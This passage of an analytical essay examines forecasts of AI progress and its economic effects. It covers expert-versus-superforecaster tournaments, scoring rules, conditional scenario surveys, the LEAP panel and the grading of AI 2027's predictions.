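The gap was much smaller on AI capabilities. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For AI writing three *New York Times* bestsellers, the experts' date was 2038 and the superforecasters' was 2050. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks.

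On the question about economic growth, which is closest to the dispute between the two worldviews, the experts' probability was roughly ten times the superforecasters'. Karger's explanation, which resembles the gradual view's account of diffusion, is that someone can expect AI to become very capable and still think that regulation and slow adoption will spread out its economic effects. Differences over when AGI will arrive explain little of the disagreement about extinction. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction caused by AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

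There is little reason to trust the smallest of these numbers. In a separate survey of the public, the organisers got answers six orders of magnitude lower when they asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. In the comments on the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, but another commenter pointed out that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates substantially. Karger said that most research on forecasting concerns events with probabilities between 20% and 80%.

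### Why so few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion and payments for persuasion hardly narrowed the gap between experts and generalist forecasters. The study could test this only for the long-run dangers, because too few people answered the shorter-run questions at both the start and the end. Karger called this a flaw in the design.

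Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the debate was too thin because people had to spread their attention over so many questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, and he would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. Another participant, on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to make their case.

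Lack of time is probably only part of the explanation. In a follow-up study in 2023, a smaller group had much longer to discuss AI alone, and their views still converged little. The institute also went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant events, where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but the difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is harder to interpret, because a person who expects AI to start automating its own research in the 2030s would also make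 ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

### The first 38 answers

In 2025 the institute graded the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

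| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four questions were independent, the Bayes factor in the experts' favour would be about 65, which Kass and Raftery would call strong evidence. But they are not independent, because faster progress in language models raises all four results. In the extreme case, where the Olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the joint probabilities would be 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the generalists, and the Bayes factor would be 3.7. The actual factor is between 3.7 and 65, but it can't be calculated from the forecasts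 because participants gave no joint probabilities.

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but they too thought the Olympiad result unlikely. They gave it less than one chance in eleven, close to the 8% that Christiano had given in his bet with Yudkowsky. Superforecasters also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Alexander cites a 2023 leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

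These gaps can be consistent with the organisers' first report, which found little or no difference between the groups on benchmark scores for 2030. The graded forecasts were for earlier dates. Two groups can also agree on the most likely score while one gives a much higher probability to an exceptional score, and in this case the exceptional scores occurred.

### How experts could win on AI and tie overall

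Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. With 80 people in one group and 89 in the other, a gap would have to reach roughly 0.3 standard deviations to be significant, even before allowing for luck in the choice of questions. So the result rules out a large difference in skill but not a modest one.

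The AI results fit with this tie because they were a small part of the test. Suppose, as a simplification, that every question was a yes-or-no question. On the four AI outcomes, the experts' average Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Now suppose that none of the other 34 events happened, and that superforecasters gave each of them 20% and experts 26%. Both groups would finish with an average of 0.122. A difference of six percentage points on many uneventful questions would cancel the experts' large lead on four. (The logarithmic score would still favour the experts, by a factor of about 4.6.)

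In this invented example, the winner also depends on the mix of questions, even if nobody's forecasting changes. With eight AI outcomes like these and 30 other questions, the experts would win, 0.176 to 0.204. With two AI outcomes and 36 other questions, the superforecasters would win, 0.081 to 0.095.

In the tournament, both experts and generalist forecasters expected climate technology to progress faster than it did, and this time the experts' forecasts were further off.

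| Quantity in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

In both fields the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made the specialists' forecasts more accurate in AI, where change was even faster than they expected, but less accurate in climate technology, where change was slow. In a tournament held only on AI, people who are optimistic about technology in general could therefore score well and appear to have insight into AI.

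The two results come from different groups of experts, AI specialists on the AI questions and climate specialists on the climate questions, so they don't show whether expecting fast change is a general habit. Testing that would require scoring the same people in several fields. If someone who expects rapid AI progress is also too optimistic about hydrogen, fusion and self-driving cars, a good result on AI benchmarks is weaker evidence of special understanding.

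### Simple baselines

The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either algorithm, but both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change is hard to beat on such questions, even for someone who understands the subject. Few of the 38 questions were about breaks in a trend, which are what most interest people who study transformative AI.

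A baseline shows whether either side in a contest between worldviews knew more than a reader could have taken from a chart. Suppose the transformative side beats the gradual side by a Bayes factor of 20, but a straight line through past data beats the transformative side by a factor of 50. The transformative side still has the better record of the two, but a planner would have done better with the line. Trend extrapolation is an especially useful baseline because *AI 2027* used much the same method for its forecasts of 2025 and 2026. If the transformative side only matches the trend line, its record does not yet support its theory about AI research speeding itself up.

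Baselines need as much care as the human forecasts. To be scored with a proper scoring rule, they must produce probabilities, for example by using the size of past changes to set a margin of error. The organisers should also fix the formula and the starting date before the forecasts begin, because an analyst who can choose which years to extrapolate from can make a trend line look accurate or inaccurate.

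### The advantage of a crowd

The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Crowds do better because individual errors partly cancel. For averages under the Brier score, the gain has an exact formula:

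Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people give an event 10%, 30% and 80%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores average 0.247. Their average forecast of 40% scores 0.16, and the difference of 0.087 is the variance of the three forecasts. The median forecast of 30% scores 0.09, which is better still. One extreme forecast cannot move the median far, but the median, unlike the average forecast, can score worse than the individuals do on average. If the event had happened, the median would have scored 0.49, against an average of 0.447 for the three individuals.

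Because the gain depends on the number of people, a comparison of medians can favour the larger group. The formula for correlated questions applies to people too. If each forecaster's error has a variance of 1 and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

0.3 + 0.7/n

If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the error variance of a group's average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is about 0.31 for 89 superforecasters and 0.38 for 9 climate experts. The experts' average would therefore have a 23% larger error variance even if each expert were exactly as good as each superforecaster. Researchers can correct for this by repeatedly drawing nine superforecasters at random, taking their median, and comparing its typical score with the nine experts' score. The imbalance would be much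 larger in a comparison between a famous proponent of one worldview and the median of 50 people who hold the other, because under the same assumptions the single forecaster's error variance is more than three times the crowd's.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run estimates to trust. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

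This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. A score from 38 questions over three years is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If lasting skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events. When such events don't happen, a careful forecaster scores barely differently from someone who gives every event a low probability.

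The questions may also have been poorly suited to testing long-run views about AI. The organisers found surprisingly high agreement on the 45 shorter-run questions between the participants most and least worried about AI. If two people make the same forecasts for 2024 but very different ones for 2100, the 2024 results can't be used to tell whose long-run view is better, and adding more participants wouldn't change that.

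### Experts and superforecasters as stand-ins for worldviews

The XPT compared professions, which are generally a poor guide to worldview. McCluskey was a superforecaster who thought the public had underestimated AI, and surely some AI specialists thought the opposite. The groups recruited also differed in that about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The experts' higher estimates may partly reflect that community's views as well as their technical knowledge.

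Superforecasters also do not represent all generalist forecasters. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe at about 30%, while the XPT superforecasters put it at 9% on a similar question. Alexander suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already take such risks seriously.

Still, the division between AI experts and superforecasters partly reflects worldview, since the experts gave explosive economic growth a 25% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2–3%. A better test of the two worldviews would group all participants by their own answers to the growth question rather than by profession, then compare their scores on short-run AI questions. The agreement on shorter-run questions suggests that the gap in scores might be small.

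All four AI outcomes in the table concern what models can do, and the gradual view does not imply that capabilities will advance slowly. A superforecaster who gave 7.2% to the MMLU result misjudged AI research but may still be right about the economy. The XPT's next wave of questions, which resolves in 2030, includes more about the economy, such as labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US economic output that comes from software and information services. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%. His doing so would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while his not doing so would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

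## Expert panels and forecasts conditional on a scenario

Someone may expect ordinary economic growth over the next decade because they doubt that AI will advance quickly, or because they expect fast progress but doubt that it will change the economy much. A growth forecast alone does not distinguish between these views, so a study of rival worldviews should ask participants how likely each scenario for AI progress is and what would follow if it happened. The second answer is a conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing assuming that another happens.

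### Separating pace from effects

With two scenarios, the two answers combine into a weighted average:

expected growth = P(rapid) × growth if rapid + (1 − P(rapid)) × growth otherwise

Two people can make the same overall forecast of economic growth while disagreeing about how likely rapid AI progress is and how much it would raise growth. For example, one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 12% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 50% chance and expects 4% and 2%. Both forecast 3% overall and would earn the same score, but if AI did advance rapidly, the first would prepare for growth three times as high as the second would.

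When two groups' totals differ, researchers can calculate how much of the gap comes from each belief. The groups below are invented.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Group B | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |

The groups' growth forecasts differ by 1.3 percentage points. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for 0.6 points of this gap, and disagreement about its effects accounts for 0.7. Group A estimates that rapid progress would add 3 points to growth, and Group B estimates 1 point. The 0.6 is the average of those two estimates, 2 points, multiplied by the 0.3 difference in the probabilities the groups give to rapid progress. The 0.7 is the 2-point difference between the estimates multiplied by the groups' average probability, 0.35.

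The averages are needed because the split depends on which belief changes first. If Group B adopted Group A's probability first, its forecast would rise by 0.3 points, and adopting Group A's view of effects would then add 1.0. In the opposite order, the view of effects would add 0.4 and the probability 0.9. The averages are therefore 0.6 for the probability and 0.7 for effects. Each belief matters more to people who hold the other strongly, and the transformative view combines both, so part of the gap between the camps can't be assigned to either belief alone.

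### What experts expect if progress is rapid

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this design in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and fewer than 3% made the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this.

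Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens research projects from years to months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home.

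A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The scenario descriptions covered only capability, and participants were reminded that regulation or slow integration could delay adoption. Under the rapid scenario, participants therefore had to assume much of the technological progress that the transformative view predicts, but they could still expect AI to spread slowly, as the gradual view argues.

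On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
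| Annual economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% |

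These answers are consistent with each other. Weighting the three growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.47%, almost exactly their overall forecast of 2.5%.

In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expects economic growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, slightly below the American average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. Superforecasters expect 4.0% and AI experts 5.3%. No group's median comes near the 30% annual growth that some writers on transformative AI consider possible. Labour force participation would also fall in this scenario, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs.

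In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They held this gradual view even after assuming very rapid progress in AI capability.

Two features of the survey limit what can be concluded from the modest numbers. The first growth period ends at the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year, so most of those five years would pass before the rapid scenario's capabilities existed. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better guide to what participants think powerful AI would do. The survey also prominently displayed charts of past growth, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to them.

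### Where the economists disagree

In a 2025 review of growth forecasts, Tom Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by fitting a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooling the distributions, and dividing the total variance into four parts. The results for economists are below.

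| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario (effects) | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is (pace) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

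For growth in 2025–2029, disagreement about effects was about fifty times as large as disagreement about pace. The other groups showed the same pattern, so the survey contradicts Cunningham, at least for its participants.

But the ratio makes pace look less important than it would be in a contest between the two worldviews. The pace component equals

(difference in growth between scenarios)² × (variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress)

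The published shares imply that, in the pooled forecasts for 2025–2029, rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, so someone certain of rapid progress and someone who thinks it impossible would differ by only that much. In the researchers' hypothetical example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Disagreement about the pace of progress accounts for 11% of the variance in this example, and disagreement about its effects accounts for 3%. Pace matters little in the survey because nearly everyone in it expects rapid AI progress to have modest economic effects, which people who expect AI to be transformative dispute.

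The survey asked for full distributions only for the rapid scenario and overall, so the analysis had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. As a result, it classifies some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. For example, suppose two economists both give rapid progress 14% and accept the median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 in every scenario, but one gives slow progress 60% and moderate 26%, while the other gives them 17% and 69%. Their forecasts for the combined scenario would differ by 0.3 points purely because of pace. This error is probably small. These two economists are at about the 75th and 25th percentiles in their probability of slow progress, and the published figures imply that a comparable pair differed by about 0.7 points in the combined scenario, so the misclassified part would be less than a fifth of the variance.

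A larger problem is that "effects" includes disagreements that have nothing to do with AI. About two thirds of the effects component for growth in 2025–2029 comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where economists may differ over immigration, trade wars or an ageing population. To isolate beliefs about AI, researchers could compare how much more growth each person expects under rapid progress than under slow progress. Pessimism about immigration would lower both of a person's forecasts and leave the difference unchanged.

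The scenarios also bundle skills that may not arrive together. One participant may picture rapid progress as advanced software with clumsy robots, while another pictures both advancing equally. Karger and colleagues accept that some disagreement about effects may really be about capability, but think the problem is limited because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. The analysis also leaves out people whose answers could not be combined into a consistent distribution. They made up 11–21% of economists, depending on the question, according to the paper's text, but about 6–16% according to its detailed results.

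For a head-to-head study, the most important number may be the uncertainty within each person's own forecast. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 3%, each with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, close to the average in the survey. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the expected evidence from one outcome is

(difference in means)² / (2 × variance) = 1 / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.26 nats

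Reaching a Bayes factor of 20 would take about 12 independent five-year periods. One five-year growth figure for one country is therefore almost no help in telling which side is right unless the two sides are much further apart than these economists were, even though a full percentage point of growth is worth a great deal of money.

### Forecasts conditional on evaluation results

The economists' scenarios start with AI that already exists and focus on its effects on the economy. A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute examined the feedback loop in AI research, an earlier step in the argument that AI will be transformative. The participants were 8 experts, chosen for their research in AI or their experience forecasting it, and 10 superforecasters.

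Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The organisers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as tripled if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Participants then repeated the forecast assuming that AI systems had reached various results on tests of research ability.

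| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Progress triples in speed before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | above 18% | below 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agree if AI passes the month-long test. Beating RE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks that take about a day, had little effect on either group's forecasts, since many participants already expected AI to do so by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI can replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

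METR concluded that observing whether AI could compete on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. That holds only if AI succeeds. A person's current probability must be the average of the probabilities they would hold after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose both groups give success a 40% chance. Failure would then leave the experts at 19.7%, because

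0.4 × 20.5% + 0.6 × 19.7% ≈ 20%

The superforecasters would fall to 1.3%. The gap, now 12 points, would shrink to 2.5 after success but widen to about 18 after failure. This calculation is approximate because medians need not follow the averaging rule exactly. But whenever two people agree on how likely a result is, if one answer would bring them closer together, the other must push them further apart. A question's value of discrimination measures how far an answer is expected to change the gap between two people, so it has to count both changes.

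The groups disagreed far more about society. The extreme events included global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. When participants assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. If both doubled their estimates, for instance, a superforecaster would go from 0.4% to 0.8% and an expert from 20% to 40%, which would widen the gap in percentage points even though they agreed about how much the acceleration mattered.

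Part of this disagreement may come from the condition itself. Experts generally took a tripling to imply AGI, while superforecasters were divided on that, so the groups were partly imagining different scenarios. Individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and with samples of 8 and 10, replacing one or two respondents could change a median substantially. The pilot is useful mainly for showing where the groups disagreed. As in the economists' survey, most of the disagreement was about the effects of fast progress.

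### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track whether people change their forecasts as evidence arrives, which a single survey can't show. LEAP is a three-year series of monthly surveys. The original panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered three waves of questions, on general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects.

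The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. Experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, and the public expected 12%. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

Profession was again a poor guide to worldview. Of 408 comparisons between two professions on a single question, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts still disagreed widely. On the share of new-drug sales in 2040 that would come from drugs discovered by AI, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave median forecasts of at least 50%, and the least optimistic quarter 10% or less. The 2026 economic survey allows better groupings because it asked participants to choose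 the statement closest to their own view. On employment by 2050, the options ranged from minimal net change, as in earlier waves of automation, to persistent structural change because AI does most jobs more efficiently than people.

In February 2026 LEAP's members answered a shortened version of that survey. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the figure in the original sample, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was again 2.5%. A higher probability of rapid progress needn't raise the growth forecast much. At the medians in the original survey, growth is 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. LEAP had different members, so the comparison doesn't show that economists changed their minds over the winter, but Karger and colleagues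 suggest that the later date may partly explain the higher probability of rapid progress.

Another wave, published the same month, shows how a panel question can mislead when it is used to compare worldviews. It asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its short summary, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many who gave an early date also thought the milestone would mean little. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the passages it quotes from the full report support its objection.

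The human score on ForecastBench is fixed at its 2024 level, and many of the questions concern weather, sport or finance, where data is easy to get and this helps AI. Developers also get many attempts. If each new system had an independent 2% chance of passing the human score by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 50 systems did. A superforecaster who expects AI to pass in 2028 for such reasons can hold the gradual view without contradiction. If AI does pass that year, superforecasters will earn the best score on a question about AI progress, and this will be evidence that they understood the benchmark.

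### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's best-known result concerned its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked experts to predict what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that one cannot derive a scenario's probability from these answers because the question did not ask for it.

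The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. Suppose someone is certain that 30% of panellists in 2030 will choose rapid, 45% moderate and 25% slow. Their correct answer to LEAP's question is then 30% for rapid, even though they think rapid has no chance of being the most common choice. Likewise, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is almost certain to win.

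An average answer of 23% is therefore compatible with many beliefs. If rapid progress happens, suppose 80% of panellists will recognise it as such, and if it doesn't, 20% will still choose that scenario. Someone who gives rapid progress a 5% chance would expect a vote share of

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

If the panel were more accurate, with 90% choosing "rapid" when rapid progress had happened and 5% when it hadn't, the same answer would imply a probability of about 21%. Readers can't tell whether a respondent is sceptical of rapid progress or takes it seriously without knowing how that respondent expected the panel to behave.

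The institute corrected the report twice in November 2025. The first correction clarified that a scenario only has to be the closest match to the world, since the many separate claims in its description need not all come true. The second removed the reference to chance, so the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The forecasts did not change, and they can still be scored in 2030 against the panel's actual votes. But the 23% is an expected share of votes, so it cannot be used directly as P(rapid) in the weighted average at the start of this section, which requires a probability.

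In the 2026 economic survey, the question was worded differently. Participants estimated the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an imagined expert panel at the end of 2030. Strictly, this is a probability about the panel's verdict rather than about AI itself. Participants also saw an earlier group's answers, which were 29.8% slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. Those figures were predicted vote shares, and seeing them may have pulled participants' probability estimates towards them.

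Both versions also rely on the opinions of a future panel to resolve the question. That is reasonable for a broad question, but forecasters must then predict the panel's opinions as well as what happens, much as with reciprocal scoring. If standards rise along with the technology, panellists in 2030 might describe progress as moderate when people in 2025 would have called it rapid.

### Only one scenario can be scored

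If the moderate scenario happens, researchers could score the probabilities people gave to the three scenarios and their forecasts for a moderate world. They could never score the forecasts for slow or rapid progress, because nobody would observe those worlds. The forecasts for rapid progress separate the transformative and gradual views most clearly, and if the economists are right to give that scenario a 14% chance on average, there is an 86% chance that nobody will ever be able to test those forecasts.

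The logarithmic score makes it possible to calculate what a study would learn in each case. For two groups that forecast both the scenario and the outcome within it, the evidence separates into two terms:

ln(Bayes factor) = ln[P_A(scenario) / P_B(scenario)] + ln[P_A(outcome | scenario) / P_B(outcome | scenario)]

The first term tests beliefs about the pace of AI progress, and the second tests beliefs about its effects. Suppose Groups A and B each put a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points around their growth forecasts. If rapid progress doesn't happen, the first term favours Group B by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The second term is zero whatever growth turns out to be, because both groups forecast 2% for that case. Group B would have the better record, but the 0.7 points of disagreement about effects, more than half of the original total, would remain untested.

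If rapid progress happens and growth is 3.5%, the first term favours Group A by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The second favours Group B by a factor of about 1.3, because 3.5% is closer to its forecast of 3% than to Group A's 5%. Combined, the two terms favour Group A by a factor of about 1.9. Researchers should publish the terms separately, since a single combined figure would hide that Group A was better on pace and Group B on effects.

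A growth question with these forecasts would provide an expected 0.5 nats if rapid progress occurred. Rapid progress has a 14% chance, so the question's overall expected value is 0.07 nats, less than a fifth of what one of the earlier 60%-and-20% questions provides. Adding more questions about the rapid scenario doesn't solve this, because none of them can be scored if that scenario doesn't occur.

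Conditional forecasts also give forecasters little incentive to be accurate. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if it applies only when the condition occurs. But someone who thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance knows that their forecast of what would follow will probably never be scored, so they have little reason to work on it carefully. The 2026 survey paid experts by the hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations, which encourages effort but does not reward accuracy.

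Even an accurate conditional forecast doesn't isolate AI's effect. A world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as easier access to capital or fewer wars. Someone who forecasts higher growth in the rapid scenario may be thinking partly of those conditions. Karger and colleagues therefore warn against treating the difference between forecasts for their scenarios as a clean estimate of what AI would cause.

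Researchers can improve the odds by choosing conditions that are closer in time and about as likely as not, and by asking what would follow from each answer. They can also add questions that don't depend on a scenario. The 2026 survey had five of these: US unemployment and inflation in March 2026, output and labour productivity growth over the year to the end of 2026, and the annual recurring revenue of the leading AI company in December 2026. All five should have answers by about April 2027. The revenue question has the best chance of separating people who expect rapid adoption from people who don't, because unemployment and inflation over a few months depend on much besides AI.

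## Scoring what each side has already published

Researchers who don't want to wait until 2030 can grade predictions already in print. This is cheap and requires no recruiting. But the forecasters answered different questions, rarely gave probabilities, and have done much of the grading so far themselves.

### The pace of AI 2027

In February 2026 two of the authors of *AI 2027* graded its predictions for 2025. The scenario gives values and dates without probabilities, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, could not use a Brier or logarithmic score. They estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantity instead. A pace of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In the simplest case,

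pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took

In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October. Counting from publication in early April, the scenario took two to three months and reality took about six, so the pace was a little under a half. (Lifland later gave it as 44%.)

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
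| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged the predictions within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power less uncertain than what AI can do with a given amount of it. That's a fair reason, and the choice lowered their own grade, but the score could be anywhere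 from 58% to 84% depending on the averaging method.

They also judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on schedule. Some of these were easy to get right. They admit, for instance, that the account of how companies train their models was already true at publication.

In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress continued at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the takeoff would instead happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

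This step assumes that the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and one of huge discontinuity after that, and that the second may not come true even if the first does. The objection is sound, because all the graded predictions come from the first story, in which the feedback loop that distinguishes the transformative view has hardly begun.

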